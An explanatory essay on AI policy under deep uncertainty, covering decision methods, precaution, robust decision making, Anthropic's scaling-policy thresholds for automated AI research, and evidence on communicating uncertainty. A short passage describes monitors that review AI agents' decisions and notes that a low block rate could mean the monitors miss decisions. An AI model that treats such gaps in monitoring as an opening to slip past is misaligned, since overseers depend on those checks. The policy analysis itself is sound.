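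A company that insures 100,000 houses doesn't know which ones will burn down this year, but past fires show roughly how many will. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this "risk". He reserved "uncertainty" for cases with no such record, such as whether a new kind of business will succeed, and economists now call this Knightian uncertainty.

Some statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because they think any decision implies a probability. If a minister would pay £1 million but not £2 million to prevent a £100 million loss, she is acting as if the chance of the loss is between 1% and 2%. Knight's defenders can reply that she might choose differently tomorrow, while the insurer's figure would stay the same.

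Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the probabilities of different outcomes or on the model for estimating them. AI fits this description because experts can't say whether progress will plateau, continue steadily or speed up sharply, and they disagree about how each would affect the economy.

### Comparing three policies

Suppose a government can wait (make no new rules until harm is clear), prepare (pay for independent testing and train inspectors) or restrict (limit the training of the largest models now). The table gives invented payoffs for each policy, where higher is better. The first expected value is based on a 60% chance of a plateau, 35% of steady progress and 5% of rapid progress. The second uses 20%, 30% and 50%.

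| Policy | Plateau | Steady | Rapid | Expected value if rapid is 5% likely | Expected value if rapid is 50% likely | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 8 | −30 | 7.3 | −10.6 | 34 |
| Prepare | 8 | 7 | −5 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 9 |
| Restrict | −2 | 0 | 4 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 12 |

To find an expected value, the minister multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. For waiting, the first set of probabilities gives

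0.60 × 10 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.05 × (−30) = 7.3

Waiting ranks best with the first set, and restricting ranks best with the second. The method's weakness is that its answer can depend on a difference nobody can measure. If the minister raised the estimated chance of rapid progress from 5% to 7%, preparing would rank above waiting.

She may not need an exact probability, though. Preparing has the highest expected value whenever the chance of rapid progress is between about 7% and 47%, so two ministers who put the chance at 10% and 40% could agree to prepare without resolving their disagreement.

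She could also start with a range of probabilities and choose the policy whose lowest expected value is highest. Across the range between the two sets, the lowest expected value is 1.2 for preparing, −1.0 for restricting and −10.6 for waiting. But someone has to choose the ends of the range, and an extreme end can determine which policy she chooses. If she extended the range to include a 90% chance of rapid progress, she would choose restricting.

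The last column shows each policy's maximum regret, which can be calculated without assigning probabilities to the trajectories. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for the trajectory that occurs. If progress is rapid, the best policy is restricting, which gives 4. Waiting gives −30, so its regret is 34. Preparing has the lowest maximum regret.

An odd flaw in this method is that adding an option nobody wants can change the winner. Suppose an adviser adds a total ban with payoffs of −20, −15 and 15. The ban's greatest regret is 30, so the minister won't choose it. But the best payoff under rapid progress is now 15, which raises the greatest regret of preparing from 9 to 20. The greatest regret of restricting stays at 12, so restricting becomes the winner.

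### Precaution and its critics

A cautious minister might look only at each policy's worst outcome. The worst outcomes are −30 for waiting, −5 for preparing and −2 for restricting, so she would restrict.

Governments endorsed a milder form of precaution in the Rio Declaration of 1992. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require a technology's promoters to show that it is safe before anyone uses it.

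Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Restricting AI might delay a cancer drug, and waiting to restrict it might allow a disaster. A minister who must avoid any step that could cause grave harm can do neither. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice only some of the dangers, often those of whatever is new.

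The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that precaution makes sense under narrower conditions. The decision-maker must lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. The threat must also be realistic. Whether AI meets these conditions depends on who is asked. A healthy person with a secure job might feel she has little to gain from faster progress, but a patient with an incurable disease would not.

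Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, argued in 2015 that the principle must also apply to the precautions it recommends. If weak evidence of a catastrophe is enough to justify restricting AI, equally weak evidence that restrictions would cause a catastrophe must count against them. This answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis when the evidence for one danger is better than for the other, but it doesn't help much when both dangers are speculative. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider the downsides of prevention.

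### Testing a policy against many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed robust decision making around 2000 as a way to look for policies that do acceptably well in many possible futures. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of scenarios. They look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to deal with them, and run the scenarios again. They then show decision-makers the trade-offs between the versions.

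In the table, preparing fails only when progress is rapid. The government might therefore add a legal power to halt the training of new models at short notice. Suppose keeping this power ready lowers every payoff by one point, but using it in time raises the payoff under rapid progress from −5 to 1, even after that deduction. The new payoffs are 7, 6 and 1, so no trajectory ends in a loss. The expected value is 6.4 if rapid progress is unlikely and 3.7 if it is likely. The minister gives up about one point compared with waiting in the first case, and does better than with any other policy in the second.

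The main weakness of robust decision making is that analysts can test only the futures they think of, using a model that may be wrong. They also choose what counts as failure. A thousand scenarios can look thorough even if they all assume, for example, that companies will obey an order to stop.

### Acting too early and acting too late

A government can also adopt the right policy too early or too late. Bengio and colleagues say an "evidence dilemma" arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly.

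Early action can leave a country with a rule aimed at the wrong thing. By 2024, American and European rules selected AI models for scrutiny based on how much computing power was used to train them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended this approach on the grounds that the most capable models had consistently used the most computing power and that the rules would spare small firms. Regulators could raise the threshold whenever a new generation of models proved harmless. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power to work out its answer. A rule that counts only the computing power used in initial training may therefore miss some dangerous models.

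When action comes late, the harm may already have happened, or people may depend on the technology too much to change it easily, as Collingridge warned. Fast progress makes each month of delay more damaging. If a law takes two years to pass and AI is improving at twice its earlier pace, AI will have advanced by then as much as it used to in four years.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that a mature understanding of AI's risks could take decades of research. He recommended that companies publish rough "if-then commitments" early, stating what they will do if their AI gains a particular capability, and improve them with experience. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, though most such efforts remain voluntary.

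### Setting the response in advance

A town on a river might agree to close its flood gates when the water reaches four metres. The water level is the indicator, four metres is the threshold, and closing the gates is the action. Agreeing on all three in dry weather avoids an argument during a storm, when shopkeepers who would lose a day's trade have a reason to say the water will stop rising.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies this idea to AI that automates AI research. One way to cross its threshold is for models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. This second route also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and that the trend would likely lead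 to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic's planned responses mainly involve security, monitoring and testing. The company says it will log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that outsiders review.

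In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It explained that this rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

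On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by six weeks, until January. It would also wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the move proactive and said no particular safety problem had caused it, so the delay is weak evidence that crossing a threshold can make a company slow down.

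### How thresholds fail

A company can fail to notice when it crosses its own threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic admits in its filings that it has identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. One reason is that test scores describe models whose development is already over. Another is measurement error. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate can't show whether the company has crossed a threshold of two.

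Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. The company also publishes indicators that might change earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists three: how much research AI leads, how well the company supervises its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In one week of July, 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work. The company's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. That rate could be low because the agents behave well or because the monitors miss decisions they should block.

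In the earlier example, the power to halt training helps only if the government notices rapid progress in time. If rapid progress has a 20% chance, the best policy includes this power only if it would work at least 71% of the time. If the chance is 50%, the power needs to work only about 40% of the time. People who expect rapid progress therefore have good reason to support even an unreliable warning system.

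Companies can also game thresholds. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company couldn't evade. Outside review helps only as far as outsiders can see the evidence, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that even the researchers who saw the evidence were very unsure how to interpret it.

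A company can avoid crossing its own risk threshold by changing the threshold. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Until February 2026, it had committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It argues that if careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That may be true, but the company now promises less than it did when its models were less powerful.

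Some revisions to companies' frameworks are improvements. In April, Anthropic replaced an ambiguous definition that could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Karnofsky, who later joined the company, expected early commitments to need such changes. He suggested judging companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Outsiders should be more suspicious when a company loosens a threshold just as a model approaches it.

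A law could stop companies from rewriting their own thresholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. The Indian Express reports that President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have opposed even a voluntary slowdown.

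### What happens to trust when experts admit doubt

Voters can judge any of these policies better if they know how uncertain the forecasts are. Officials often fear that admitting doubt will make people stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

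In the first experiment, one group read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read about tigers in India or global temperatures in the same three formats. Across all topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 on a seven-point scale with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement.

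When the researchers combined their four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. Ranges hardly changed trust in the people behind the number, while verbal statements lowered it by 0.21. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and adding a range made no significant difference to their trust.

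A small fall in trust in a number may be reasonable, since someone who learns that a figure could be off by 70,000 should rely on it a little less. Single words such as "estimated" didn't reduce trust, mainly because readers didn't notice that the words signalled uncertainty.

Unemployment figures describe the present, and people might react differently to forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 2,309 people in Britain either a current figure for daily Covid deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Ranges again had no significant effect on trust, while vague verbal statements lowered trust in the numbers. The Covid forecast is closer to an AI forecast than unemployment figures are, but it covered only a week, and some AI forecasts cover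 decades.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies of environmental risks in which 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### Why "likely" is not enough

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to make words about likelihood precise by tying them to fixed probability ranges. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

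Readers don't reliably interpret the IPCC's probability terms as intended. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues asked Americans what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report were meant to convey. People's answers were too close to 50%, so they took "very likely" to mean something much less certain than the IPCC intended. Giving them the official definitions didn't solve the problem. A larger study in 24 countries, published in 2014, found the same pattern, and readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

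The debate about Anthropic's threshold shows how this can happen with AI. METR called it "plausible" that the July models had crossed the threshold. A reader could take that to mean "probably", but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. "We think the chance is below 50%" would have been much harder to misread.

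### What an honest forecast contains

A forecast can be accurate and still mislead people who don't know what the forecasters were asked. A public statement about AI's trajectory should therefore include the question's exact wording, a range, the spread of opinion among experts, their track record, and what would change the estimate.

For example, LEAP's organisers could have announced their 2025 forecast about the Millennium problems like this:

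> We asked 277 experts how likely AI is to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2030. A solution counts only if the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises it, which takes at least two years. The median answer was 20%, and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 50%. In an earlier tournament, experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. A complete, computer-checked proof would greatly raise our estimate.

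This statement would not have predicted the proofs of 2026, but readers would have learned from it that many experts put the chance of the event much higher than 20%, that similar forecasts had been too low, and that the official answer would lag behind the mathematics.

Because the forecast is itself a probability, the statement gives no separate range. A forecast of a quantity, such as economic growth, needs one.

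### Whether admitting doubt causes delay or alarm

Companies that profit from a danger can use doubt to delay action. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", and tobacco companies spent decades claiming that the evidence on smoking was unsettled. AI companies could likewise cite a wide range of forecasts as a reason to delay action.

But a wide range isn't an argument for waiting, because it also includes fast and dangerous trajectories. In the worked example, waiting is best only for someone who is quite sure that progress won't be rapid. The more she doubts this, the stronger the case for preparing. Officials can make this clear by saying what they will do while they remain unsure.

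The evidence that stating uncertainty alarms people is also weak. Van der Bles and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on people's mood. In a 2025 study, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave about 2,400 Americans different dates for major advances in AI, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing jobs to automation but hardly changed which policies they supported. Participants read only a single short text, and months of frightening news might have a larger effect. But many Americans already want AI companies to slow down, so keeping quiet about uncertainty would not keep the public calm.

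False confidence also causes harm. If a government announces that AI will replace most office workers by 2030 and it doesn't, people may ignore the next warning. If the government instead promises that little will change, office workers who are then replaced by AI will have had no time to retrain.

Officials can also set a date to review the evidence again. Amodei has said he may extend Anthropic's delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The public therefore knows when to expect a decision, but could hold him to it more easily if he had also said how much progress would be enough.
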